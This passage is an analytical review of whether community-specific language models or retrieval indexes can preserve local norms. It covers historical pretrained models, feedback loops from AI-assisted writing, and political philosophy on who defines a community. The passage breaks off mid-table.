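*Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on attitudes. The study turned 12 moral questions from long-running opinion surveys into unfinished sentences, such as one about a married woman taking a job when her husband can support the household. talkie and GPT-5.5 completed each sentence many times, and their completions usually expressed opposite views on 10 of the 12 questions. For example, talkie's completions described marriage between people of different races as "unsuccessful".

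The difference is large, but the researchers chose contested topics, and four of the questions came from a list ranked by how far public opinion had moved. They also compared talkie's answers with the oldest available Gallup results on eight questions. Its answers matched the majority on five, while guessing would match about four. Gallup's polls began in 1935, so some of the mismatches may reflect changes in opinion after talkie's cutoff.

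Yakura and colleagues did not test talkie's web-trained twin or ask GPT-5.5 to answer as someone from 1930. That one-line instruction alone might have reversed many of GPT-5.5's answers, so the experiment can't show that separate pretraining was necessary.

### Comparison with a modern model told the period

*Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gave modern models a historical context and tested how well their answers fit the period's writing, though it did not test attitudes as such. Its 866 questions, each with a specified context, were drawn from 187 texts published between 1831 and 1930. One asks how an Indian nationalist historian writing in 1922 would describe Macaulay's role in bringing Western education to India, and one of the wrong answers comes from a British colonial report. Both views appeared in English before 1931, so cutting off a corpus at that date would not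 separate them.

In one test, the researchers checked whether a model gave the real historical answer a higher probability than the wrong or anachronistic ones:

| Model | Missing text | Writing in context | Knowledge and inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| talkie | 40% | 25% | 44% |
| talkie's web-trained twin | 18% | 14% | 34% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9% | 10% | 37% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, further trained on period text | 36% | 15% | 34% |

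talkie beat its twin in every column, which is good evidence that the pretraining corpus matters. Further training on period text brought Qwen close to talkie at filling in missing text, but not at writing in context. Style accounts for some of these differences, since a modern model finds old-fashioned sentences improbable whatever they say.

The ranking reversed when models wrote their own answers. On writing in context, talkie's chat version scored 33 and GPT-6 Astra scored 71, on a scale where real passages average 90. The modern models assign lower probability to the real answers than talkie does, but the best of them can write a more convincing answer. That ability matters more for the host in Jakarta, who needs one good answer.

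The modern models still tend toward caricature. Underwood and colleagues found misplaced "thee"s and "thou"s and overly pious female characters. When the researchers shuffled the contexts so that they no longer matched the questions, GPT-5.4's writing score fell only from 68 to 54, so much of the score evidently didn't depend on the right context.

### How modern influence returns

Like any pretrained model, talkie needed post-training before it could hold a conversation. Levine and colleagues first trained it on question-and-answer pairs made from old etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias. They then had talkie respond to new prompts and trained it toward the responses that Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged better. Finally, they trained it on conversations between talkie and Claude Opus 4.6.

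The judge's average rating of how well talkie followed instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. But Levine and colleagues acknowledge that training with a modern judge inevitably makes the model less true to its period, and a smaller version wrote in listicles afterward. They hope to use historical models as judges in future.

The same thing could happen with norms. If a community in Jakarta used a commercial model to rate its own model's advice during training, the ratings could reintroduce American customs that the pretraining text had excluded.

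A community's own texts can also skew a model if they come from a narrow genre. The historian Benjamin Breen, who tested the vintage language model talkie before its release, argues in *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?* (Res Obscura) that etiquette manuals in its training data shifted its chat persona toward late Victorian parlor manners. When he asked 100 copies what year it was, the median answer was around 1860.

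Luo and colleagues tried to keep modern language out of TypewriterLM's post-training. Each answer in their training data could use only words from a particular historical passage, plus a short list of function words such as "the", and a program discarded any answer that broke the rule. Claude Opus wrote questions to fit the first 1,000 answers, and people reviewed them. The researchers then trained TypewriterLM to write questions for many more answers, which produced 287,860 usable question-answer pairs.

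Restricting TypewriterLM's training data reduced its performance only slightly. In a comparison on 376 prompts, the judge preferred its response 46.5% of the time over the response from GPT-1900, a smaller historical model that had trained on freely written modern answers.

Modern models still had some influence, because they ranked the first answers and filtered the later pairs. A rule against modern words can exclude "smartphone", but it can't stop a modern model from favoring passages that suit modern taste. A living community could reduce this influence by having its members write the questions and choose the answers, and an advice column already contains both questions and answers.

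### How much text does a model need?

Kocur (2026), in *Wieszcz-XIX*, a study of historical Polish, uses a common rule of about 20 training tokens for each parameter:

parameters ≈ tokens ÷ 20

By this rule, 20 million tokens support a model of one million parameters. A newspaper that printed ten 800-word columns a week for 50 years would produce about that much text, counting one token per word. talkie has 13,000 times as many parameters.

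| Model | Tokens in the corpus | Parameters by the rule | Actual parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lüshi-1840 | 1.24 billion | 62 million | 983 million |
| Largest Polish model | 6.7 billion | 335 million | 349 million |
| TypewriterLM | 54 billion | 2.7 billion | 7.24 billion |
| talkie | 260 billion | 13 billion | 13 billion |

The rule describes the best use of a fixed amount of computation, so it is not a strict limit. Developers can train a larger model by repeating the text, as Luo and colleagues did about 2.6 times and Liu about 4.8 times. But repetition has limited value. In the Polish experiments, a second pass through the corpus improved predictions about half as much as moving to the next larger model.

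### What a smaller corpus yields

Kocur, an independent researcher, released the Polish models in October 2026. He collected 3.1 billion words published between 1800 and 1918, mostly from periodicals, and trained models with 47, 107 and 349 million parameters. Training all three took six days on one rented graphics processor and cost about $104, so finding enough text is a much greater obstacle than money at this scale.

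Kocur's models learned the language of the period well. Spelling shows most clearly how training on period texts compares with putting sample texts in a modern model's prompt. Polish writers of the time used both an older spelling, as in *komisya*, and the one that later became standard, *komisja*. When Kocur gave two modern Polish models a heading that asked for a 1905 newspaper in period spelling, they still used the modern form at least 96% of the time. When he put four period passages in the prompt, all in the older spelling, the modern form fell to 45% in one model and 77% in the other. His own largest model used it 3% of the time.

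If we treat the modern spelling as the default, the passages had a weight of a little over 0.5 in one modern model and about 0.2 in the other, as people who doubt a community-only index would expect. However, these were small models without post-training, and a spelling habit may be easier or harder to change than a norm.

The Polish models are far from able to give advice. They only continue text, and can process just 1,024 tokens at a time. Asked when the Berlin Wall fell, the largest one wrote that it had collapsed in 1896 and killed a crown prince. Its story stayed consistent with the scene, except that a servant entered a room before knocking. The 107-million-parameter model's story no longer followed the scene within four lines.

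They also reproduce the prejudices of their sources, including antisemitic claims when the prompt raises the subject. Kocur advises against offering them to the public without a filter. A model trained on a community's own archive would likewise reproduce the community's prejudices along with its customs, and the community would have to decide which of them to filter out.

### Which communities have enough text?

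Only communities with very large written archives could train a useful assistant this way. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. Few living communities have nearly that much. At 20 tokens per parameter, the K2 Team's 16 billion tokens of Indonesian, Turkish and Persian would support only 800 million parameters, even if the three languages shared one model. Ten times as much text would support 8 billion parameters, a little more than TypewriterLM has.

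Those are whole languages, each used by many communities. Even the Buddhist and Daoist canons in Liu's corpus, which come from religious traditions with long written records, total only 177 million characters, enough to train a model of about 9 million parameters. A village, a diaspora or an online forum would usually have less text. Such a community could still train a tiny model to study its vocabulary and spelling, but to build one that gives advice, it would have to start from a model that others had pretrained.

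## Do separate corpora stay distinct once people write with AI?

Separate corpora will probably stay distinct only if people write with a model that learns mainly from their own community. This conclusion rests on mathematical models and simulations, because nobody has followed real communities long enough to test it.

Tests of a community-only index use a fixed archive, but a living community keeps adding to its archive. A columnist in Jakarta may draft next month's column with the same shared model that advises the host. When that column enters the index, it may bring the model's default with it, just as a model's suggestions made Indian participants' essays more American.

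### How writers and a model influence each other

Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026), in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*, describe a writer's style as a set of rates, such as how often the writer uses certain words or sentence constructions. Each writer has a preferred style that never changes. In every round, the writer moves part of the way toward a target that mixes this preference with the language model's style:

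target = (1 − λ) × preferred rate + λ × model's rate

The conformity parameter λ runs from 0, where the writer ignores the model, to 1, where the writer copies it completely. It represents pressures such as the rewards readers and reviewers give to polished, standard prose. A separate parameter sets how far the writer moves in each round, which affects how soon the writing settles but not where it settles.

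Thejaswi and colleagues compare three arrangements. In the first, everybody uses a fixed shared model. In the second, the developer keeps updating the shared model on what everybody writes. In the third, each writer has a personalized model that learns partly from that writer and partly from the whole population.

The equations concern style, not content, so applying them to norms is an analogy. The gift example shows how they work. Let each community count as one writer, with preferred rates for opening gifts at once of 0.9 (American) and 0.2 (Indonesian). Let the shared model's rate be 0.8, and let λ be 0.6. With a fixed model, the two communities' writing settles at these rates:

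American: 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.84

Indonesian: 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.56

More than half of the new Indonesian texts would favor opening the present at once, although Indonesians' preferred rate is 20%. The gap between the communities shrinks from 0.7 to 0.28. The formula has the same form as the toy model of separation, with 1 − λ in place of w, but it describes what people write and therefore what their archive will contain. If the Indonesian writers moved a tenth of the remaining distance to their target in each round, they would be halfway there in about seven rounds.

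### Updating the shared model on everyone's writing

Updating the shared model lets Indonesian texts influence it, but this does not seem to solve the problem. If both communities' texts count equally, the model's rate moves from 0.8 to 0.55, the average of the two preferred rates. American writing settles at 0.69 and Indonesian writing at 0.41.

The gap is still 0.28, because the shared model's rate cancels out of it, as the default does in the toy model:

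gap = (1 − λ) × preferred gap = 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28

Updating therefore moves the common point that both communities lean toward, but it doesn't restore the distance between them. It also evens out the error, which falls from 0.36 to 0.21 for the Indonesian texts and rises from 0.06 to 0.21 for the American ones.

Equal weights also favor the Indonesians. If Americans wrote 90% of the text the developer used, the shared rate would settle at 0.83 and Indonesian writing at about 0.58, slightly worse than with the fixed model.

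Updating the shared model leaves the gap between two communities unchanged only if both conform equally (have the same λ). Otherwise, updating can widen or narrow the gap, depending on who conforms more and where the model started. Thejaswi and colleagues simulated 100 writers with randomly chosen levels of conformity. The writers ended up less diverse with the updated model than with the fixed one (0.067 against 0.083 on a measure of the average distance between writers). The researchers caution that this ordering depends on their settings.

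### Giving each community its own model

The personalization parameter ρ is the share of a personalized model's new material that comes from its own writer. The rest reflects the average of everyone's writing. With equal λ, the equations give

gap = (1 − λ) ÷ (1 − ρλ) × preferred gap

In the gift example, with both communities weighted equally, the results are:

| Arrangement | American writing | Indonesian writing | Gap |
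|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed shared model | 0.84 | 0.56 | 0.28 |
| Updated shared model | 0.69 | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Personalized, ρ = 0 | 0.69 | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Personalized, ρ = 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| Personalized, ρ = 0.9 | 0.85 | 0.25 | 0.61 |
| Personalized, ρ = 1 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.70 |

Personalization works because the model drifts toward its own community's writing, so members who conform to the model are largely conforming to one another. At ρ = 1, the outside influence eventually disappears, and the community returns to its preferred rate for any conformity strength λ below 1.

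At ρ = 0, each community has its own model, but every model learns from the same pooled text, so they all become identical and the outcome is the same as with one updated model. This would happen if a company sold each community a separately branded assistant but updated all the assistants on its combined user data.

The simulations followed the same pattern. Diversity between writers started at 0.175, and after 200 rounds it was about 0.057 at ρ = 0 and 0.171 at ρ = 1. At ρ = 1, it dipped for the first few rounds because all the personalized models began as copies of one base model. A community that measured its writing soon after adopting such a system might therefore see a loss that later partly reversed.

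A community-only index is not quite the case of ρ = 1. In these equations, a personalized model gradually replaces everything it started with, whereas an index leaves the shared model's weights alone. Thejaswi and colleagues don't analyze this arrangement, but we can combine their equation with the toy model. If the assistant gives weight w to the archive and 1 − w to its default, and new writing comes to dominate the archive, a community's writing settles at

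[(1 − λ) × preferred rate + λ × (1 − w) × default] ÷ (1 − λw)

With w = 0.9, Indonesian writing settles at 0.28, close to the preferred 0.2. With w = 0.46, the value used earlier to illustrate a system that has to find and infer unstated customs, it settles at 0.47. The advice also gets worse because the archive behind it has changed. At w = 0.46, the share of Indonesian hosts the system tells to open the present at once starts at about 52% and eventually reaches 65%. An index that only weakly overrides the default would therefore become less faithful as members wrote with it.

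### From style to norms

The assumption that preferences never change is the hardest one to apply to norms. A writer might prefer short sentences for decades, but children learn customs from what people around them do, say and write. If each generation prefers the rates at which the previous generation's writing settled, then with λ = 0.6 and a shared model, fixed or updated, the gap falls from 0.7 to 0.28, then to 0.11 and 0.04. With fully personalized models, it stays at 0.7. In that case, personalization would matter even more for norms than for style.

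Other features of the analogy exaggerate the danger. Writers in these equations influence one another only through the model, while real hosts also learn from relatives and guests' reactions. A person can also accept a chatbot's phrasing in a column about birthdays and still leave presents by the door. People's behavior could conform much less than their writing does, and no study here has measured conformity in behavior.

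Thejaswi and colleagues also let writers choose λ for themselves. Each weighs the rewards of standard prose against the discomfort of abandoning a personal style and the value of standing out. If others value distinctiveness, writers who conform at all conform more than is best for the group, because they don't consider how their own style adds variety for everyone else. With one set of parameter values, writers choose λ = 0.6 when 0.33 would be best for the group. But the proof assumes that writers' differences from the model are unrelated to one another. Neighbors who share a custom differ from the model in the same way, so the result may not hold inside a community.

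Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, study beliefs and values directly. In their mathematical model, people and an AI system try to estimate an unknown quantity. The AI learns from people's opinions, and people treat its answers as independent evidence, so they count their own opinions twice. The group becomes confident in a wrong answer whenever

number of users × the AI's trust in each user × each user's trust in the AI > 1

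where full trust is 1. For 100 users, trust just above 0.1 on each side is enough. A gift custom has no single correct value, but the same double counting could entrench whatever lean the system happened to have early on.

The group also used a small language model to simulate 100 people with views on contested topics. The simulated people consulted an AI authority without knowing that it was summarizing their own opinions. Their views grew more alike, and on one topic, two opposing camps had nearly merged into a single position after 200 rounds.

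Qiu and colleagues argue that personalizing models shrinks this echo chamber but doesn't remove it. A partition could therefore keep Jakarta's customs distinct from Chicago's while gradually reducing disagreement within Jakarta. Their evidence from records of real conversations with GPT models is mixed. The range of concepts in users' messages dropped after some new versions appeared, but in other cases it grew.

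### When models train on one another's output

In *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, Hodel and West (2025) divided a fixed amount of Wikipedia text among 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of a small language model. Each copy trained on its portion and then generated text, which became training data for the next round. They ran ten rounds with models from two families, each model having about 125 million parameters. After every round, they measured perplexity on unseen text from real Wikipedia articles. Lower perplexity means that a model predicts the text better.

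A single model did best at first because it had all the text, but its predictions got worse quickly as it trained on its own output. The group of 16 models started badly, with each trained on a sixteenth of the text, and then improved. Averaged over the ten rounds, groups of four did best in both model families. With models of about 350 million parameters, the best group size rose to 16. Replacing a tenth of the generated text with real text in each round helped the single model most but hardly changed the best group size. Hodel and West suggest that a model gains little from its own output but can learn from the output of a model trained on different material.

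The researchers compare their divided models to models built for particular communities, but their experiment is weak evidence about communities. They divided the text at random, so each model received a sample of the same Wikipedia instead of a distinct group's writing. They also pooled and shuffled all the output after every round before dividing it again. This is roughly the case of ρ = 0, the mixing that a partition is supposed to prevent. Finally, two models with equally low perplexity could give the same advice about presents, or advice that nobody in either community would accept.

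One of their smaller tests comes closer to partitioning the data. They trained one model on Wikipedia and another on Penn Treebank, a collection of news text, and tested each on its own kind of writing. From the first round, the two models predicted better than a single model trained on both. But specialized models would have this advantage even if nobody wrote with AI, and the test didn't measure whether the two remained distinct.

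Hodel and West also found that the original model predicted text from the early rounds especially well, which suggests that this text resembled its pretraining data. They conclude that training on such text pulls a model back toward what it learned in pretraining. A community that trained an adapter on AI-assisted columns might therefore strengthen the default it hoped to weaken.

Cutting off all exchange has a drawback too. In *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?*, Vu, Reeves and Wenger (2025) studied models that combine private data with text from other models. The models could learn concepts missing from their own data, but they could also become more alike on tasks they shared. A small community might want new medical vocabulary from such an exchange without adopting its neighbors' gift customs.

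### How AI-assisted text changes an index

AI-assisted text can affect the answers a model gives from an index without retraining the model. In *RAG Collapse*, Druck and Smith (2026) had models answer each question ten times from a set of web pages. They then had the models expand their answers into articles, used these to supplement or replace the pages, and repeated the process. About 80% of the 1,528 simulations ended with ten answers that named the same items or paraphrased one another.

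One question was about the best streamers on Twitch, a video site. At first, GPT-5.2 named some streamers in only two or five of its ten answers. After five rounds, it named each streamer either every time or never. After a similar collapse in the gift example, where 20% of hosts follow a custom, the system would recommend that custom to everybody or to nobody.

A single article was often enough to start the process. In one comparison, the model cited articles made from its own answers at a rate of 38.9%, other AI-generated pages at 9.4%, and human-written pages at 7.4%. Higher quality, as judged by GPT-5.2, explained only part of the difference. Druck and Smith could not tell whether the model was favoring its own style or its own conclusions. If the reason is style, a local column that a model only polished might also crowd out columns that members wrote without AI.

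Each of the nine runs of the Twitch simulation also ended with a different set of surviving names. Two communities' archives could likewise stay far apart simply because different texts happened to survive in each. Their separation would look healthy even though neither archive reflected its members. The simulations probably overstate how fast a real archive would change, since they added no new human writing along the way. They also used requests for information, many of them for lists of products or places, rather than requests for advice about customs.

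Accuracy tests may not reveal that AI-written text is displacing a community's own writing. In *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, Yu, Kim and Kim (2026) mixed ten web documents with up to 20 AI-written ones for each of 1,000 questions. When AI-written documents made up two-thirds of the collection, they made up about 80% of the top ten search results, yet answer accuracy stayed at roughly 70%. A community's index could similarly keep giving the right dates for festivals while drawing less and less on what its members had written.

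A pooled store gives different models another way to influence one another. In *LLM Web Dynamics*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2025) had an American, a Chinese and a French model repeatedly answer a question about Bitcoin's future. Each model read posts from a pooled store and then added its answer. The store began with 20 collected posts, and after 60 rounds about 90% of it was machine-written. The models' answers differed at the start but were nearly identical by the end. The experiment used only one question and didn't compare the pooled store with separate ones. Separate stores would prevent one community's archive from directly influencing another's, but a model shared by the communities could still add its default answers to each archive.

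### Recording how each text was written

A community that wants to keep its archive distinct should record how people used AI in a text when the text enters the archive, because software can't reliably detect this later. Druck and Smith note that AI detectors are easy to fool, and that researchers know less about how they perform on AI text that a person has edited. A writer can also take the substance of an article from a chatbot and write every word by hand, so a column that repeated American gift advice in Jakarta slang would pass as entirely human.

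A yes-or-no label for AI use would therefore lose too much information. A useful record would include the date, the model, and whether the model corrected spelling, translated, rewrote the prose or supplied the ideas. Correcting a columnist's spelling is unlikely to change the advice about presents, while a draft that a model wrote from a one-line request could consist almost entirely of the model's default. Some contributors will forget or prefer not to say, so the archive also needs an "unknown" category. Yu and colleagues similarly recommend checking where a text came from before it enters an index.

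The operator could use these records to retrieve only texts that members wrote without AI. In the example with w = 0.46, the system would keep telling 52% of Indonesian hosts to open presents at once, instead of drifting to 65%. The corresponding share in members' own new writing would settle at 39% instead of 47%, but it would not return to 20% because members would still be reading the system's advice.

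Leaving out every assisted text would also exclude members who rely on a model to write, such as people who are less confident in the written language. An archive that stopped when chatbots arrived would gradually become outdated as a record of how people behave. The alternative is to keep all the texts and compare them. If 20% of this year's unassisted columns favor opening presents at once and 50% of the assisted ones do, the model is a likely cause, though people who write with AI may already differ from those who don't. Comparing assisted and unassisted texts by the same author would help separate the two explanations.

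If both figures rise together, the custom may really be changing, or people who write unaided may have absorbed the model's advice. To tell which, the community would also need a baseline of texts written before its members began using the model. It should keep those texts for training as well. Vu and colleagues cite several studies in which models trained on generated text avoided collapse when developers retained some of the original human data.

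## Who defines a community, and who loses from the separation?

In practice, whoever chooses the texts defines the community. The members most likely to lose are those who write little, disagree with the prevailing custom, or have no other assistant to use. The gift example has so far assumed that the Indonesian community has a ready-made archive and a known share of hosts who open presents at once. A real community has neither until someone decides who belongs to it and which of their texts to include.

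### Communities that wrote their own rules

The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), an organization that works on public input into AI, let groups make some of these decisions themselves. CIP's *Community Models* describes three of these groups. Sri Lankan journalists who cover technology policy wanted a model that could explain it in Sinhala, Tamil and English, with local examples. Nigerian digital influencers wanted one that would respect the country's religious and cultural diversity and suggest local solutions before outside ones. The third group, the Second Life Project, consists of people returning to society after long prison terms. Some members' therapists work for parole departments and can pass on what they hear to parole agents, so members needed somewhere safer to ask questions.

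Each group wrote a constitution, a list of principles for its model. Members proposed principles and voted on one another's through pol.is, an online polling tool. The software sorted members into opinion groups by their votes and kept only the principles with high support in every one of these opinion groups. To answer a question, the model analyzed it against the constitution, drafted a response, checked the draft against the principles and revised it.

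The models therefore relied on stated principles and had no archive to search. This avoids having to infer unwritten customs, but the principles have to be specific. Second Life's rule of putting legal counsel ahead of contact with a parole officer could easily change an answer, while "be respectful" probably wouldn't. CIP found that people agree on values like respect much more readily than on what a model should do about them.

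The voting rule could also bring back the shared model's default. Suppose the 80% of Indonesian hosts who set presents aside and the 20% who open them at once form two opinion groups. A principle that favored setting presents aside would fail because the smaller group would reject it. This would protect the minority from the majority, but the constitution would have no principle about presents, so the model would fall back on American advice. Both groups might approve a principle requiring the model to explain that families differ and ask what this family does.

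All three groups finished their constitutions and received working models, but members often made little use of them. CIP reports no comparison between these models' answers and an ordinary chatbot's, but recommends making one side by side in future work. The project is good evidence that nonexperts can write rules for a model, but we can't tell from it whether the rules kept anyone's norms distinct.

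CIP concluded that a personal chatbot was the wrong place for community rules, since individuals can already prompt a chatbot to suit themselves. It now recommends such rules for school districts, hospitals and courts, where no single user controls the system. That makes sense, but it also makes the choice of rules more important, because a pupil or patient who dislikes them can't switch to another app.

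### Where should the boundary go?

Much of the research on cultural norms in language models treats countries as communities. Taras, Steel and Kirkman (2016), in *Does Country Equate with Culture?*, combined 558 studies of work-related values to test whether this is reasonable. Only 16% to 21% of the variation in values lay between countries, and the rest lay within them. Occupation, divided into seven categories, accounted for about half of the variation in one value, the acceptance of unequal power. The researchers suggest that a lawyer in Manhattan may have more in common with a lawyer in Shanghai than with a construction worker a few blocks away.

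This counts against national indexes, but less than the percentages suggest. Consider a yes-or-no custom in two communities of equal size, with rates equally far above and below 50%. The share of variation that lies between the communities is then the square of the gap between their rates:

share between communities = gap²

If 72% of one community and 28% of the other open presents right away, the gap is 0.44. About 19% of the variation is then between the communities and the rest is within them, yet advice that is right for most people in one community is wrong for most people in the other.

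The real figure for individuals may be lower, because Taras and colleagues worked with sample averages, which hide differences among the people in each sample. They note that Geert Hofstede, whose value dimensions they used, found that country explained only 4.2% of the variation in survey responses. By the same formula, that gives rates of about 60% and 40%, so a national index would have much less to preserve. But these figures all concern values, and the researchers say that country may be a better guide to customs and language.

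An operator could draw smaller boundaries, but Perry (2014) points out that individuals typically belong to several cultural groups, and that different groups matter for different choices. The host in Jakarta might follow a family custom for presents, a professional one for emails and a religious one for condolences.

Where boundaries are drawn also affects who holds power. In *Human Rights and Ethnocultural Justice* (1998), the political philosopher Will Kymlicka describes how states have weakened minorities by redrawing internal borders, without taking away anyone's individual rights. After the Revolution, France deliberately split the Basque and Breton regions when it divided itself into 83 departments. Governments have also absorbed minorities into larger units where they are outnumbered, as happened to Hispanics in nineteenth-century Florida.

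The operator of an index could do the same by accident. In an index of all Indonesian writing, a search might seldom return a Sundanese column, because so many other columns would compete with it. The system would protect Indonesian customs from American ones while flattening differences within Indonesia.

### Whose writing represents the community?

An archive overrepresents people who write. Suppose older people make up half of the Indonesian hosts, and 10% of them open presents at once, compared with 30% of younger hosts. The overall rate is 20%. If older people write 90% of the newspaper columns in the archive, and all the columnists describe their own habits, only 12% of the columns will favor opening presents at once. A model could reproduce the archive exactly and still misrepresent the younger half of the community. If values follow occupation as closely as Taras and colleagues found,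 the archive may also partly record the values of columnists.

Some writers also have an interest in how others see the tradition. Kymlicka warns against relying on elites to say what a group's traditions are, since they may be protecting their position from challengers inside the group. Apparent conflicts between tradition and human rights are often disputes over who may interpret the tradition. An index can settle such a dispute without anyone noticing, because models tend to follow the norms in their prompts even when those norms are false.

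One argument for partitioning is that the pretraining corpus is skewed too, and a community can't inspect or correct it. The editors of a local archive can count who wrote its texts and see who is missing. They can also collect written principles from people who don't write columns, much as Yao and colleagues did for Re³Culture.

But adding contributors won't help much if someone else has already fixed the categories. Mushkani (2026), in *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses*, calls this ontological flattening. An ontology here is a system's working assumptions about what exists, what it can measure and what counts as evidence. Flattening happens when a system converts a contested idea into a fixed category, erases the disagreement, and gives the people affected no way to revise the result.

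Mushkani illustrates this with projects on urban spaces. In one, participants proposed 634 concepts for judging public spaces, which workshops reduced to six criteria, such as safety and comfort. The researchers used majority votes to turn people's comparisons of images into training data. Many comparisons came out neutral, which could mean the tradeoffs were balanced or the pictures didn't show enough to judge. Recording only a preference for one image or the other would lose that information. In another project, participants linked an inclusive street to acceptance and belonging, but the model had only images and could drift toward judging how streets looked.

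A gift index could lose information in the same way. An engineer might record each family's custom as "opens at once" or "waits", but some families care that no guest's present looks poor beside another's. These families would open a single visitor's present at once but wait at a party, so either label would be wrong in one of these situations.

These projects are Mushkani's own earlier work, and they illustrate the problem but don't show how common it is. Mushkani accepts that every technical system has to simplify. Simplifying is legitimate if the designers explain their choices, record known disagreement and let affected people challenge the categories.

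Engelmann and Movva (2025), in *LLMs’ Pluralistic Compatibility*, separate pluralism in how developers build a model from pluralism in the values it expresses. A company could fill an index with Indonesian columns without consulting any Indonesians, and the answers might still be faithful. CIP, by contrast, gave people control over the rules but didn't measure the answers. Engelmann and Movva also argue that designers should state why pluralism matters in each application. For the host in Jakarta, the purpose is good advice, so fidelity matters most. A group trying to keep a dialect alive might care more about separation.

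Control by some members doesn't give a system authority over the whole community. *Value pluralism and AI value alignment* argues that collective approaches to alignment can fall short of democratic legitimacy. A few journalists can reasonably write rules for their own research tool, but that doesn't give them a mandate to write rules for all of Sri Lanka.

### Protecting a group or restricting its members

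The case for protecting minority cultures begins with their value to individuals. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kymlicka argues that people's self-respect is tied to the respect their culture receives, and that giving up one's culture is very hard. Members of a minority may lack the easy access to their culture that members of a majority have. Language models add to this inequality if an Indonesian has to name a country to get suitable advice about presents and an American doesn't.

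But protection can also give a group power over its own members. Kymlicka's *Politics in the Vernacular* (2001) distinguishes external protections, which limit what the larger society can do to a group, from internal restrictions, which limit dissent within the group. Kymlicka supports external protections as long as they don't let one group dominate another, but he rejects internal restrictions that take away members' basic civil or political rights in the name of tradition.

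The same index could protect its users or restrict them. It protects the host in Jakarta, who chose it and can use another assistant whenever it seems wrong. A school would be restricting its pupils if it gave them an assistant that could search only texts approved by the community's elders, and blocked everything else.

The philosopher Susan Moller Okin argued that a test based on civil and political rights can miss much of what happens to women in minority cultures. Many customs concern marriage, housework and children, so a group can respect women's formal rights while families teach daughters to expect less than sons do. Okin wanted women, especially younger women, to take part in negotiations over group rights, because older women may have come to defend the existing order.

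A community's archive may draw its texts about women's lives mostly from people who benefit from the current arrangements. If a young woman asks whether to take a job in another city, a perfectly faithful index might return the answer that daughters stay near their parents. If the women who left stopped writing for the local paper, the archive would contain little about how they fared.

The best reply is that many women who object to a custom want to change their culture from within. Kymlicka notes that members who demand their rights often do so to take part in interpreting the group's traditions. He adds that some groups restrict their members partly because the larger society has denied the groups other ways to protect themselves. Replacing the local archive with American advice would ignore these women as well. They would gain more from an archive that included their writing.

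Other liberals accept some internal restrictions if members have an effective right to leave, and *Politics in the Vernacular* cites Okin on how hard it is to say what makes that right effective. Opening a different chatbot is quick, but it is not a real exit for someone whose parents read her chat history or who has to use the assistant her school provides.

### What do communities lose by hearing only from themselves?

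A partition can fail even when each community gets faithful advice. Suppose a guest from Chicago attends the birthday party in Jakarta. The guest's assistant searches American columns and says the host will open the present right away. The host's assistant searches Indonesian columns and says to put it aside. Both answers are accurate about their own communities, but neither person learns the other's custom, so the guest goes home believing the present was a disappointment.

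People also use other cultures to examine their own. *Liberal Multiculturalism Reconsidered* argues that people can fully evaluate their values only by comparing them with those of other cultures. For example, someone who waits until the giver has left to open a present hasn't really chosen to wait if they have never heard of opening it in front of the giver.

Another worry is what the legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls group polarization. When like-minded people discuss an issue among themselves, they tend to end up with a more extreme version of the view they started with. This happens partly because most of the arguments they hear favor that view, and partly because people adjust their opinions to look good to the group. An assistant that searches only one community's texts could similarly supply mostly one side's arguments, so a custom that 80% of hosts follow might come to look like an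 obligation.

Sunstein's argument is about people deliberating together, usually on political or legal questions, which is quite different from a host asking one question about a present. Sunstein also recognizes that separate discussion has benefits, because it lets people whose views are rarely heard elsewhere work out what they think. *Model Plurality* likewise argues that meaningful differences between models could allow new values to emerge.

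A shared model doesn't guarantee exchange. If it gives everyone American advice, neither the host nor the guest learns that another custom exists. Exchange requires customs to remain distinct and people to be able to find out about them. A partition can help keep customs distinct, but it makes it harder for people to discover those of other communities.

### What if a local norm would harm someone?

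Suppose a woman asks a model whether to report her husband's violence, and every relevant column in her community's archive advises families to settle such matters privately. An index that worked perfectly would help the model give her the same advice.

Kymlicka sees no justification for exempting minority self-government from human rights limits, because a group's leaders can mistreat its members as badly as an outside government can. But he also explains why minorities may distrust those who enforce these limits. Many American Indians don't want the US Supreme Court to review tribal decisions, even though their leaders affirm the rights in the Constitution, because the court had upheld the seizure of their land and political power and no Indian had served on it. Many leaders have been willing to accept international monitoring if it also covers how well the United States honors its treaties.

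When a community uses a shared model, the developer sets many of the model's limits in post-training and is also responsible for the default that the community wants to escape. The community might reasonably trust an independent reviewer more than the developer, especially if the reviewer also checked whether the model was overriding harmless local customs.

Outsiders can also be wrong about what is harmful. Advising someone to confide in a therapist is usually sensible, but it could put a member of the Second Life Project at risk. CIP says outside experts would probably have missed the group's need to put legal counsel first.

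A deeper objection is that the limits themselves may favor one way of life. *The Problem with Liberalism* quotes Kymlicka's statement that liberals can support minority rights only as far as those rights respect individual freedom. A community that puts duty to family first may ask why it should accept that standard. This objection has some force when the question is whether an adult daughter should move away, but very little when the question is about violence, because the person asking would suffer the harm and may not accept the custom at all.

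Mushkani also supports limits, for example on views that deny other people equal standing or enable targeted harm. Whoever excludes such a view should record what it was, why they excluded it and who decided, preserve the dissent when that is safe, and offer a way to appeal. These requirements would make it harder for a developer to present its own preferences as safety rules.

In the woman's case, the system can tell her that many people in her community would keep the matter private, that she doesn't have to, and how to get help. A partition can therefore preserve the description of a norm even where a shared limit overrides the advice. No such limit is needed for presents.

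### Letting members change the boundary

One way to handle disagreement is to keep several indexes for one community and let users choose among them. This helps only if each index contains enough text. Take the older and younger hosts again, with the same American default of 80%. The table gives the share of each group that the system would advise to open presents at once:

| Arrangement | Older hosts (true rate 10%) | Younger hosts (true rate 30%) |
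|---|---|---|
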